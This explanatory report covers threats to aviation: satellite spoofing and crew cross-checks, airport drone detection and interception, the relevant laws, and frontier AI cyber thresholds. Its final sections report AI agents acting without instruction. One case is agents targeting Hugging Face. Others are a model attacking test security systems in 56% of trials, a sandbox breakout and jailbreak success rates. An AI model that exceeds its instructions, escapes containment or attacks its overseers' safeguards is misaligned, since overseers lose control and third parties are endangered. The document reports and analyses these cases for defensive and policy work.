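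All 30 pilots handled the three flights without a major incident. But they flew alone, and a second pilot might have spotted the problem sooner or shared the work. They also knew the study was about cyberattacks, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. Smith and colleagues tested attacks meant to disrupt a flight, not to crash it, so the result doesn't show that crews would survive a more dangerous attack.

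### Checking the satellite position

A crew can check a satellite position against the aircraft's inertial system, which measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. The inertial system needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. But small measurement errors build up, so the calculated position drifts.

Suppose that the drift is at most 2 nautical miles an hour, a round figure for illustration, since the real one depends on the equipment. After three hours, the inertial position could be 3 × 2 = 6 nautical miles out. Drift could therefore explain a 6-mile difference from the satellite position, but a 60-mile difference would mean that something else is wrong. If the aircraft has several inertial units that agree with each other, the satellite position is more likely to be wrong.

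The check is too coarse to rely on near the ground. After three hours it would accept a satellite position that was off by 5 miles, which may be harmless over an ocean but could be fatal among mountains.

It can also fail because many navigation computers combine satellite and inertial positions. Satellite positions don't drift, so the computer uses them to correct the inertial estimate. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe how electric air taxis do this with a Kalman filter, a calculation that gives more weight to the source with the smaller expected error. If the computer accepts a false satellite signal, it moves the inertial estimate towards the wrong position too.

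In a simplified example, the false position is 60 miles from the aircraft's true position, and each update closes 10% of the remaining gap between the aircraft's estimate and the false position. After 22 updates, the gap is 60 × 0.9²² ≈ 5.9 miles. The estimate and the false position now agree to within 6 miles and the check raises no alarm, but the estimate is about 54 miles from the true position.

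A well-designed filter might reject a sudden jump of 60 miles. The designer can also keep a separate inertial estimate that is never corrected by satellite data, and check satellite positions against it. Switching off the satellite receiver doesn't repair an estimate it has already corrupted, so the crew would need a position from another source.

### Signatures, beacons and procedures

Satellites can sign the data they broadcast, which lets a receiver reject forgeries. Europe's Galileo system offers such signatures to civilian users. They protect an airliner only if it has a certified receiver that checks them, and they don't stop jamming. The receiver also has to check when signals arrive, because an attacker can record a genuine signal and replay it with its valid signature.

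Receivers that use several satellite systems at once are another option. IATA says they can improve reliability, but it wants airlines to weigh their higher cost and consider whether they would work if interference covered every satellite frequency.

Aircraft can also find their position from radio beacons on the ground, and controllers can direct them using radar. IATA asks governments to keep enough of this older equipment working, especially the landing guidance at airports. It also wants controllers to have a system that warns them when an aircraft is too low, using the height the aircraft calculates from air pressure rather than from satellites. Landing guidance has no authentication either, as the simulator study showed, so a crew who fall back on it should check it against another source, such as their distance from the runway or the lights beside the runway.

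Much of the remaining protection comes from routine procedures. IATA advises airlines to check before departure for warnings of interference and for routes and approaches that don't need satellite navigation. In flight, crews should confirm their position with a controller before they start troubleshooting, and report the interference. EASA (2026) added standard phrases for these conversations to its guidance in July, so that tired crews and busy controllers don't have to improvise.

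EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, says that short-term steps such as making pilots aware of the problem have contained the threat so far, but that "more needs to be done" (quoted in Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). Simulator training is an obvious option. In the study by Smith and colleagues, 28 of the 30 pilots thought it would be valuable, but some worried that it might teach pilots to ignore their instruments. Instructors could reduce that risk by mixing false warnings with real ones.

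### Confusing a crew and steering an aircraft

Nobody in these incidents or tests guided an airliner to a place of their choice. An attacker may need only one convincing signal for a minute or two to confuse a crew. Steering the aircraft is harder, as it is with drones, because the attacker would have to keep deceiving the crew for much longer without any of their independent checks exposing the false signal.

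The TCAS scenario came closest to giving an attacker control of the aircraft, because pilots climbed and descended in response to the false warnings. But those manoeuvres were brief and only vertical, and most pilots eventually turned the instructions off. The greater danger was that a manoeuvre would bring the aircraft too close to a real one or injure passengers who were out of their seats.

The experts quoted by OBOZ.UA also think spoofing is unlikely to bring down an airliner. One of them, Brian Smith, calls the idea that it could lead a pilot from cruising height into the sea "fantastic". The article describes a greater risk near mountains, where a small error matters more and spoofing may also have disrupted the terrain warning system.

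Thousands of airline flights have passed safely through military interference, but that is weak evidence of how well a crew would handle a targeted attack. Armed forces that want to confuse drones have no reason to make a false position convincing to an airline crew, while someone targeting a particular airliner would take more care.

Confusing an aircraft can also contribute to deaths, even if nobody gains control of it. RNTF says people have already died as a result of interference. Its *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) shows Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which crashed in December 2024, killing 38 people, but that aircraft had come under Russian fire, so interference alone can't account for the crash. Aviation Week's *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* (2026) says the crash of a King Air, a small twin-engine aircraft, earlier in 2026 "underscores concerns about GPS".

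An AI agent might help an attacker track an aircraft and time the false signals, but someone would still have to put a transmitter within range of the aircraft.

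## Detecting and stopping hostile drones

A drone can damage an aircraft without sending it any false signals. The crew can do little about one that flies at them, so people on the ground have to defend the aircraft. They have to detect an object in the air, identify it, decide what to do, stop it if necessary and investigate afterwards.

### Explosives beside a cargo plane

Late on August 4, 2026, a drone carrying explosives turned up next to a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. The authorities defused the device, closed both runways and diverted several flights, according to AsiaOne's *Drone with explosives found at German airport* (2026).

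The Irish Times' *How luck, not security, prevented disaster at Leipzig airport* (2026) credits a defective detonator and an alert bus driver with preventing disaster. The Brussels Times' *German airport installs special radar after drone threat* says that an airport employee shot the drone down, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. UAV DACH, a European drone association quoted in Fakti.bg's *The dramatic case in Leipzig*, says the drone reached the airport unnoticed and people found it by chance, which would mean that no sensor gave a warning.

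The police set up a drone-detecting radar at the airport after the incident. In October, *Germany accuses Russia of a drone bomb attempt at Leipzig* (Stanovych, 2026) reported that Germany's eight biggest airports were getting detection systems. Air traffic control watches the approach and departure paths and alerts the police, who remain responsible for stopping a drone.

That handover has to be quick. A drone detected 2 km away and flying at 15 m/s arrives in 2,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133 seconds. In that time, a controller has to notice the alert and call the police, and an officer with the right equipment has to find the drone and act.

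### What each sensor picks up

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Its own radio pulses, reflected by objects in the air | Very small objects and anything behind a building | Birds |
| Radio receiver | Signals between a drone and its pilot | Drones that aren't transmitting | Other radio equipment |
| Camera, visible or infrared | Shape, movement or heat | Objects in fog or outside its field of view | Distant birds, aircraft and lights |
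| Microphones | The sound of rotors | Distant drones, especially near jet engines | Other machinery |

Defenders combine sensors because each supplies information the others lack. A radar can search a wide area and measure distance, but it shows a drone only as a moving dot. A camera can show what the dot is once someone points it in the right direction. A radio receiver may identify the drone's model by comparing its signal with a library of known ones, and receivers in several places can locate the source of the signal, which can lead the police to the pilot.

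The FAA tested such equipment at five American airports. Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report that the FAA made 14,772 flights with 42 drones to test 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them. Only 62% of the detection technologies and 33% of those for stopping drones completed the programme. Suppliers dropped out mainly because of radio problems or poor performance. These completion rates don't measure what share of drones any product detected.

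The trial's early observations include a need for layered sensors and problems caused by stray signals. The FAA also warns that detection equipment may interfere with an airport's communications and navigation, so an airport can't simply add sensors until it detects every drone.

The FAA planned to turn the results into a performance standard. According to AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report*, an advisory committee also asked for minimum standards and a way to test detection systems at airports. In March 2026, the FAA told GAO that research on the effects of these systems was still under way. Without a common standard, an airport has to rely heavily on the supplier's claims.

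### A hundred false alarms for two drones

Suppose a radar near an airport tracks 10,000 birds and two drones a day. Software labels each track as a bird or a drone, and it is right for 99% of birds and 99% of drones.

Software that correctly classifies 99% of birds and 99% of drones will still produce mostly false alerts if birds outnumber drones by 5,000 to 1. Among 10,000 birds and two drones, it would wrongly flag 100 birds (10,000 × 0.01) and correctly flag about two drones (2 × 0.99). Only two of about 102 alerts, or 2%, would be real. For even half of the alerts to be real, the software would have to be right about 99.98% of birds.

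A camera could then check every alert. If its software is also right 99% of the time and its errors are independent of the radar's, it clears 99 of the 100 birds. That leaves one false alarm and 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1.96 drones, so about two thirds of the remaining alerts are real.

Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more drones. The radar alone misses one drone every 50 days on average, and the pair misses one about every 25 days. If that is unacceptable, a defender could raise an alert when either sensor flags a track, but would then get about 199 false alarms a day.

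The improvement depends on the sensors making different errors. If half of the birds that trigger false alarms on the radar also trigger them on the camera, perhaps because a large gliding bird resembles a small aircraft on both, 50 false alarms remain and fewer than 4% of alerts are real. A radio receiver complements radar well because birds don't transmit. But radio silence doesn't prove that a track is a bird, since some drones fly without a command link.

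Two drones a day is also a high figure for most airports. Cologne/Bonn recorded 15 drone incidents in 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Drone halts flights at Cologne/Bonn Airport for 2.5 hours* (2026). If each involved one real drone and the airport had 10,000 bird tracks a day, the radar alone would raise 36,500 false alarms a year. Two independent sensors would cut that to 365, but only about 4% of alerts would be real. A third independent sensor would cut false alarms to about four a year.

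Software can separate birds from drones partly by how they move. Rotors spin many times a second, while wings usually beat more slowly, and both movements create a rhythm in the radar reflection. It is harder to establish how well this works in practice. Lyons and Patterson's summary of the largest of these trials gives no error rates for birds.

A buyer needs to know how often the system flags birds as drones and how often it misses drones, with both rates measured at a site with similar birds. A supplier's "accuracy" figure is no substitute for these two rates. In the example above, software that labelled everything a bird would never detect a drone, yet it would be right about 10,000 of 10,002 tracks, an accuracy of 99.98%.

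Even correctly identifying an object as a drone may not show whether it is hostile, because many drones have permission to fly. According to Fakti.bg, France built a surveillance system for the 2024 Paris Olympics that distinguishes registered drones from others. UAV DACH wants everything flying at low altitude to carry an electronic identity. That would leave fewer unknown drones to check, though an identity doesn't show what the pilot intends.

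### When to close the runway

Airports have good reason to stop flights on weak evidence. If a half-hour closure cost £200,000 and a collision cost £200 million (both figures are invented), closing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeded 0.1%. Closing the runway for a doubtful sighting may therefore be sensible, even if most such sightings turn out to be false alarms.

False alarms cause the most trouble when they recur. Fakti.bg's *Drones disrupt flights at Jersey airport* (2026) reports that when drones disrupted the airport in October 2026, flights could resume only after 30 minutes without a new sighting. If an airport applied this rule to 100 separate false alarms a day, it would need 50 hours of closure, more than twice the length of the day. Each new report also restarts the 30-minute wait, so a few mistaken witnesses can keep an airport shut for hours.

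Gatwick Airport, near London, closed for nearly three days in December 2018 after repeated reports of drones near its runway. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the closure led to more than 1,000 cancelled flights and 140,000 stranded passengers. Nobody recovered a drone, and the police admitted months later that there may never have been one.

Suspected drones also closed European airports in autumn 2025. Copenhagen Airport shut for nearly four hours on the night of September 22, and *2025 European drone sightings* lists the outcome as undetermined. Cyprus Mail's *Europe on alert as drone and airspace violations surge across the continent* (2025) reports that Brussels and Liège closed on the evening of November 4. According to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*, further sightings near the two main airports around Brussels led to shutdowns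 on November 6 and 10. Gamereactor's *Denmark's Aalborg Airport temporarily closes over suspected drone threat* reports that the airport closed for about an hour on November 16 before police established that there were no drones.

Euronews (2025) found that drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. The Belgian air traffic service skeyes recorded 46 drone events in 2025, compared with eight the year before. More than half of the 2025 events came in one wave in November, and the numbers were back to normal in December. The counts alone can't show whether somebody flew a lot of drones for a few weeks or people who had read about drones started looking for them.

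Airport closures continued in 2026, and some still began when someone spotted a drone by eye. Fakti.bg's *Drone temporarily halts Berlin-Brandenburg Airport* reports that several people noticed a drone at around 8 p.m. one evening and that the airport stopped flights 20 minutes later, for about 45 minutes. At 15 m/s, a drone covers 18 km in 20 minutes, so a closure that slow would not have protected an aircraft from a drone heading straight for the runway. Berlin recorded 28 sightings in the first half of 2026, compared with eight in all of 2025.

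Tower staff at Genoa's airport spotted two drones on November 19, 2026, and the airport closed for four hours that evening even though it had radar. The drones later vanished from the radar, according to Report's *Unidentified drones prompt closure of Genoa airport* (2026). On November 27, Cologne/Bonn airport stopped flights for about two and a half hours, and nobody has confirmed how many drones were involved or who they belonged to.

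Good detection would shorten closures by helping staff dismiss mistaken reports and see when a real drone has left. A system that raised a hundred false alarms a day would make closures worse.

### Ways to stop a drone

| Method | Risk to others | Cost per use | Near an airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Can disrupt navigation, emergency radio and other drones | Low | Difficult, because aircraft depend on radio too |
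| Protocol takeover | Low if the drone obeys | Low | Well suited to common commercial models |
| Fixed nets | Low | Only repairs | Useful around parked aircraft and buildings, but not over a runway |
| Interceptor drones | Falling wreckage, less if they catch the drone in a net | Varies widely | Possible once other traffic has cleared |
| Guns | Stray bullets and falling wreckage | Low | A last resort |
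| Lasers | A falling drone, and danger to anything behind it | Low, but expensive to buy | Only with clear sky behind the target |

In protocol takeover, the defender's equipment analyses the link between the drone and its pilot, interrupts the pilot's commands and sends its own. The defender can then land the drone at a chosen spot and keep it as evidence. iHLS's *Why AI Alone Can’t Keep Drones Out of the Sky* recommends this method over jamming or shooting because interceptors that destroy a drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars per use, and because an airport can stay open during a takeover.

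The article gives no success rate, however, and it acknowledges that larger or radio-silent drones need other defences. The FAA included takeover and radio interruption in its trial, but only three of the nine technologies for stopping drones finished the trial. Takeover is therefore the method to try first against an ordinary commercial drone, but an airport shouldn't rely on it alone.

Jamming gives the defender less choice about where the drone ends up. A jammed drone follows its lost-link procedure, which might bring it down on the runway.

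Defenders need a much surer identification before firing a gun or laser than before trying to take over a drone's radio link, because the target may not be a drone. With the two sensors in the earlier example, one alert in three is still a bird. A takeover attempt does nothing to a bird, but shooting at it sends bullets across an airport. The target could also be an airliner. According to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025), several reported drones in Europe turned out to be ordinary aircraft or helicopters.

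Some governments are buying more destructive anti-drone defences. The Netherlands plans to spend up to €2.5 billion on mobile weapons platforms, an anti-drone cannon, and detection and jamming equipment. A cannon may make sense at a remote military base, but it would be a poor choice for a busy airport such as Schiphol.

Recent tests haven't supplied the numbers a buyer would want. In June, ExecutiveGov's *SkyValor UAS Completes JIATF-401 Counter-Drone Demonstration* (2026) reported that an American system had detected, tracked and defeated drones at a Marine Corps base in Arizona. It doesn't give the number of drones that took part or got through. The military task force that ran the test adopted standard evaluation guidelines earlier that year, which could make systems easier to compare if it publishes the results.

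### Defending with a swarm

A group of drones could surround an attacker that a single interceptor might miss. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of this, in which three small quadcopters defended a ground robot against a fourth. The defenders used no satellite navigation and sent each other no messages.

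The defenders first circle the robot. When the attacker comes within 3.5 m of the robot, they circle the attacker instead. If the attacker then comes within 1 m of the robot, they close in on the attacker to collide with it.

Each defender keeps its place in the circle by adjusting its turning speed according to its two neighbours:

turning speed = normal speed + k × (1 ÷ gap behind − 1 ÷ gap ahead)

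The gaps are angles around the circle, and k sets how strongly the drone reacts. If the neighbour ahead is closer than the one behind, the result in brackets is negative and the drone slows down. If the gaps are equal, the correction is zero. Three drones should settle 120 degrees apart, and if one crashes, the other two spread out without any instructions. While the drones circled the moving robot, the gaps ranged from 60 to 180 degrees, but the drones didn't collide.

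Because the defenders don't use satellite positions or reports from each other, neither kind of false data can spread through the group.

The test conditions were easy, though. The quadcopters were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room measured their positions, and the researchers added noise to imitate real sensors. They assumed that every drone could see in all directions and that nothing blocked its view. The robot moved at no more than 0.36 m/s, and the attacker made no sharp manoeuvres. The drones landed instead of colliding, to avoid damage. Silveria and colleagues describe a successful defence from start to finish but give no success rate over repeated attacks.

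The test differs from a real attack most in speed. The defenders circled the attacker for nearly 40 seconds before it crossed the inner boundary. A drone flying at 15 m/s would cover the 2.5 m between the two boundaries in about a sixth of a second. To get 40 seconds, the defenders would have to detect it 600 m from the inner boundary, with sensors they can carry. A defender would most want a swarm against several drones attacking at once, a case the researchers have left to future work.

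In a test closer to field conditions, AFRICOM (2026), the US military command for Africa, tried a system called CURTAIN CALL in California from April 27 to May 1. When cameras and other sensors detect a threat, they alert a person, who can launch a "curtain" of drones to intercept it. The command says the system tracked coordinated attackers and responded faster than in February. Its announcement doesn't include how many attackers the drones stopped, and it describes the system as still short of deployment.

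### After the drone has gone

*German investigators find another drone, explosives near Leipzig Airport* (Towfigh Nia, 2026) relays German media reports that several drones may have taken part in the Leipzig attack. One was on the airport grounds and another may have hit a DHL cargo aircraft. Investigators found a third in a nearby field on August 14, ten days after the first, and then what may have been more explosives. The attackers may therefore have planned something larger than the public first heard about. A radar recording from that night could have shown how many drones there were and where they came from.

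Most investigations find less evidence. UA.News' *Flights were suspended at a German airport due to an unidentified drone* reports that Norwegian police closed their inquiry into the drone sightings that shut Oslo Airport in September 2025, citing "insufficient evidence" that there had been any drones. That doesn't prove there were none, but the airport had still closed.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 drone reports from 11 European countries between August and November 2025. According to The Moscow Times, Trouw found that only four involved confirmed Russian drones, all of them in Poland, Romania or Moldova. For 40, no image, radar track or wreckage showed that a drone had been there. At least 14 others had ordinary explanations, such as aircraft, ships or stars, although Trouw's map suggests that three of those were hobby drones.

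Novaya Gazeta Europe's *They came from the east* (2025) interprets the same months differently. It counts at least 49 incidents since August, 23 of them near airports, and says that witnesses typically saw groups of 10 to 15 drones moving in coordinated patterns. If true, that would be remarkable, because Ukraine's own swarms usually have three to eight drones. But these swarms are so far only a claim. The article also says that most investigations had reached no official conclusion, and a coordinated group of 15 should be easier to record than a single drone.

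Airports can help later investigations by saving the sensor data from every alert, including those the software dismissed as birds. If someone finds a drone in a field ten days later, an investigator can then search the saved data for its track.

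## Who has to act, and under which rules

An airport can save its radar data without asking anyone, but it usually needs the police or the armed forces to stop a drone. Only the drone's manufacturer can properly repair its software, and only an AI company can restrict a model that runs in its own data centre. The table gives a main rule for each party, using European rules where possible because they cover nearly all the parties.

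| Party | Main rule | In force | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and robot makers | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | Secure design, updates, reports of exploited flaws | Products that new attack tools make unsafe after sale |
| Fleet operators | EU Regulation 2019/947 | Since the end of 2020 | Registration, and permission for riskier flights | Liability for an AI's decisions |
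| Airlines and aircraft makers | EASA's Part-IS | Makers since October 2025, airlines since February 2026 | A system for managing information-security risks | Radio signals without proof of origin |
| Airports | EASA's Part-IS | Since October 2025 | The same | The power to stop a drone |
| AI developers | EU AI Act | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models | Where the danger thresholds lie |
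| States | Beijing Protocol | Since 2018 | Punishing hijacking by technological means | An AI that acts without instruction |

### Who may disable a drone

In the United States a drone is legally an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. The law also bans private jamming. In 2020 four federal agencies warned that even using a radio receiver to read the content of a drone's signals may break surveillance laws. Radar seldom raises this problem. Congress has made exceptions for the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security when they protect certain sites. In December 2025 it gave similar powers to state and local police and prison authorities if their staff complete federal training and use approved equipment. It did not extend these powers to a stadium's private guards.

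The EU lets each member state decide who has to act. In Germany, for example, the police are responsible for stopping drones at airports.

In the United Kingdom, unauthorised jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. A law passed in 2021 lets the police order a pilot to land a drone and gives senior officers more grounds to authorise interference with one. In October 2025 the government announced plans to let soldiers shoot down drones near military bases.

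Restricting guns and jammers makes sense, because an untrained person could endanger aircraft with them. There is less reason to restrict protocol takeover, in which the defender lands the drone by radio. A government could let trained airport staff use that method inside the airport boundary and leave everything else to the police. Otherwise it needs authorised officers on site, because a drone can arrive within minutes.

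### Registration and remote identification

American owners must register any drone that weighs at least 250 g, and lighter ones if they use them for work. Since September 2023, most registered drones have had to broadcast an identity and the positions of the drone and its control station, although the FAA did not fully enforce this until March 2024. In the EU, operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 g or carries a camera, and many models have had to broadcast similar information since January 2024. Britain lowered its registration limit to 100 g in January 2026. It has started to require remote identification on new models, and most older drones must have it by January 2028.

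A drone's remote identity works like a car's number plate. It lets the police trace a careless pilot, but someone planning an attack has no reason to register.

Rout and Kumar consider how to add a regulator to the drone network that could enforce flight restrictions as they change. They find that today's drones lack the hardware and software for this. But if a regulator could command every drone in a country, an intruder who broke into its computers might be able to do the same.

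Commercial fleets need more than registration. Under the EU regulation, operators normally have to assess the risks and get authorisation before flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed US rules for such flights, including cybersecurity duties for operators.

### What manufacturers owe after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software sold in the EU. It exempts products certified under EU aviation law, so it applies to robot mowers and ordinary consumer drones but not airliners. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates throughout a declared support period. A company that seriously violates the act can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

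The reporting duty started on September 11, 2026. If a manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Finding a flaw doesn't normally trigger this duty. Azdoufal was not attacking anyone, so DJI might not have had to report the flaw in its vacuum cleaners, but it would have had to fix it.

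The Act requires a conformity assessment before sale, and a new one only if the manufacturer substantially modifies the product. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents undermine this arrangement. He identifies four assumptions behind the law:

- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it sells the product.
- Attacks are rare enough to notice.
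- Repairs keep up with discoveries.

He thinks the law can still work without the first assumption, since a manufacturer with too many flaws to fix can repair the most dangerous ones first and document its reasons. The other three assumptions are harder to do without. If a robot passes its assessment in January and a new AI agent finds a way into it in February, the robot is no longer safe, but the law doesn't require a new assessment because the manufacturer hasn't changed anything.

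His most striking evidence is a count of 3,549 flaws and the exploits written for them. The median time from a flaw becoming public to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Some of that fall may come from how the data were collected. If the years refer to when each flaw became public, attackers have had years to exploit a flaw from 2018, while one from 2025 can be in the data only if somebody exploited it quickly. The count also excludes flaws nobody has exploited. Attackers are probably getting faster, but the figures may exaggerate how much.

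Mayoral-Vilches wants continuous AI defence, which his company sells, and wants regulators to reassess products when attackers' abilities change. He acknowledges that an AI defender could be attacked and that continuous defence would cost manufacturers money. He goes too far when he calls the certificate false soon after sale, because it doesn't promise permanent security and the Act separately requires updates. But he is right that a new attack tool can make thousands of unchanged products unsafe at once, and the Act has no procedure for that.

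The Act should already cover some of the robot flaws found so far. It requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, which should rule out a mower fleet with a default administrator password.

### Airlines, aircraft makers and airports

Part-IS, the EU's information-security rules for aviation, has applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 16, 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 22, 2026. Each organisation must identify digital risks that could affect flight safety, reduce them, watch for incidents and report serious ones within 72 hours.

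These duties concern how an organisation works. An inspector can ask how an airline protects its servers and pilots' tablets, and such a check could have caught the servers that Santamarta found on the public internet. But even an airline with an excellent security programme has to use TCAS equipment that accepts unauthenticated messages, because changing that requires an international standard.

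In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles aviation cybersecurity for airlines and airports, and the FAA handles it for aircraft. Since March 2023 the TSA has required airlines and airports to separate their networks, control access, monitor for intrusions and install security fixes. In 2024 the FAA proposed general requirements to replace many of the special conditions it writes for individual designs. Manufacturers would know the requirements earlier, but the proposal concerns new designs and design changes, so it would do little for an old Boeing 757 whose design isn't changing.

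### Hijacking by "technological means"

The Hague Convention of 1970 defined hijacking as something done by a person on board an aircraft in flight, so it did not cover a hacker on the ground. The Beijing Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since January 1, 2018, removed the requirement to be on board. It covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally seizes or exercises control of an aircraft in service by force, threats or "any technological means". The Protocol requires only the states that have joined it to make this a crime with severe penalties and to either prosecute or extradite any suspect they find.

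Under the Protocol, an aircraft is "in service" from the start of preparations for a flight until 24 hours after landing. The Protocol would therefore not cover an intrusion into an aircraft in long-term storage, although the intrusion would probably break national computer-crime laws. It also excludes military, customs and police aircraft.

Misleading a crew with false signals is a less obvious case because the pilots keep control of the aircraft. A companion treaty, the Beijing Convention, fits it better because it covers interference with air navigation facilities that is likely to endanger an aircraft in flight, and it defines those facilities to include signals and data. The convention also makes it an offence to use an aircraft in service to cause death or serious damage, which covers the later stages of the hijacking scenario.

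### When nobody gave the order

Both treaties apply to a person who acts intentionally. If someone tells an AI agent to hijack an aircraft, the agent is a tool, and the prosecutor's main difficulty is proving that the person gave the instruction. But an agent might seize an aircraft while working on something else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed its agents to target Hugging Face in July. If agents targeted an airline without being told to, there might be nobody with the intention the Protocol requires.

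Other laws don't require proof of intent. Britain's Air Navigation Order, for example, makes it an offence to endanger an aircraft recklessly or negligently. A court could ask whether the operator knew the agent had previously exceeded its instructions, and why the agent had access to aircraft. The answers would depend heavily on records of the agent's actions and permissions, so an operator should keep those records where the agent can't alter them.

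Victims often don't have to prove intent to get compensation. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight. For roughly the first $200,000 in damages, it is liable even if it was not at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a drone with defective software could claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but would normally have to show that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

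*AI-driven drones and airport cybersecurity*, by Vodolaskova, Polishchuk and colleagues, describes how responsibility can be spread among the AI developer, the drone's manufacturer, its operator and the airport. It notes that the EU drone regulation contains no principles for AI liability and calls for the law to treat AI as a legal subject. The gap is real, but making AI a legal subject would not help much. An AI has no money to pay victims unless the law makes someone provide it, and a company might try to blame the software for its own poor decisions. The paper's examples of AI at airports are also weak, because it treats erratic flight paths as possible signs of autonomy when a person can fly a drone erratically too.

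### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's position is that responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The states and people who decide to use an autonomous weapon remain answerable under international law, but no treaty deals specifically with such weapons.

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible new instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to spend the next year negotiating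 a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

Governments did not agree to a new treaty on autonomous weapons at the review conference in Geneva, which ran from November 16 into the early hours of November 21. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian and the Associated Press, reports that more than 100 states wanted one and that Ukraine was among those that supported or could accept it. Russia obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to stop the proposal. Governments agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant step but admitted that it fell short of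 what the Secretary-General had hoped for.

Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. Under that definition, Russia's V2U would probably qualify, but Swarmer's drones would not if a person authorises each attack. A treaty using the definition could restrict what armies buy and use, which would also leave fewer such weapons for criminals to steal. It would not cover a hijacked airliner or a hobby drone flown manually into a crowd.

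### AI developers' thresholds

AI companies have written most of the rules for the models themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that have published policies on severe risks. Companies began doing this voluntarily in 2023. Most of the policies use capability thresholds. Under these, a company describes a dangerous ability, tests whether a model has it, and promises stronger safeguards if it does.

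*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, identifies two common cyber thresholds. A model crosses one if it helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out whole attacks by itself. According to the report, companies have no shared definition of "significant" help and have not settled how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

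OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and develop working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

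On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full administrator rights. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest training run until August 28. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

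OpenAI has to guard against both people who misuse the model and a model that acts without permission. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would still have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The company therefore adds separate software that looks for misuse across conversations.

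To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement under those conditions, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

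The Frontier Model Forum lists six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and none of the thresholds mentions drones, robots or aircraft. Newer documents also use broad categories. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act, adds harmful manipulation.

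"Critical systems" could include an airliner's flight computers, but Astra's published results concern browsers and operating systems. They show that Astra can find new flaws in well-protected software, which raises the risk for a fleet's online service, but not whether it could take control of a certified flight computer. A model that helped somebody plan an attack with drones they had bought might fall well below a cyber threshold, because the plan need not involve hacking.

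### The case for stricter duties, and against

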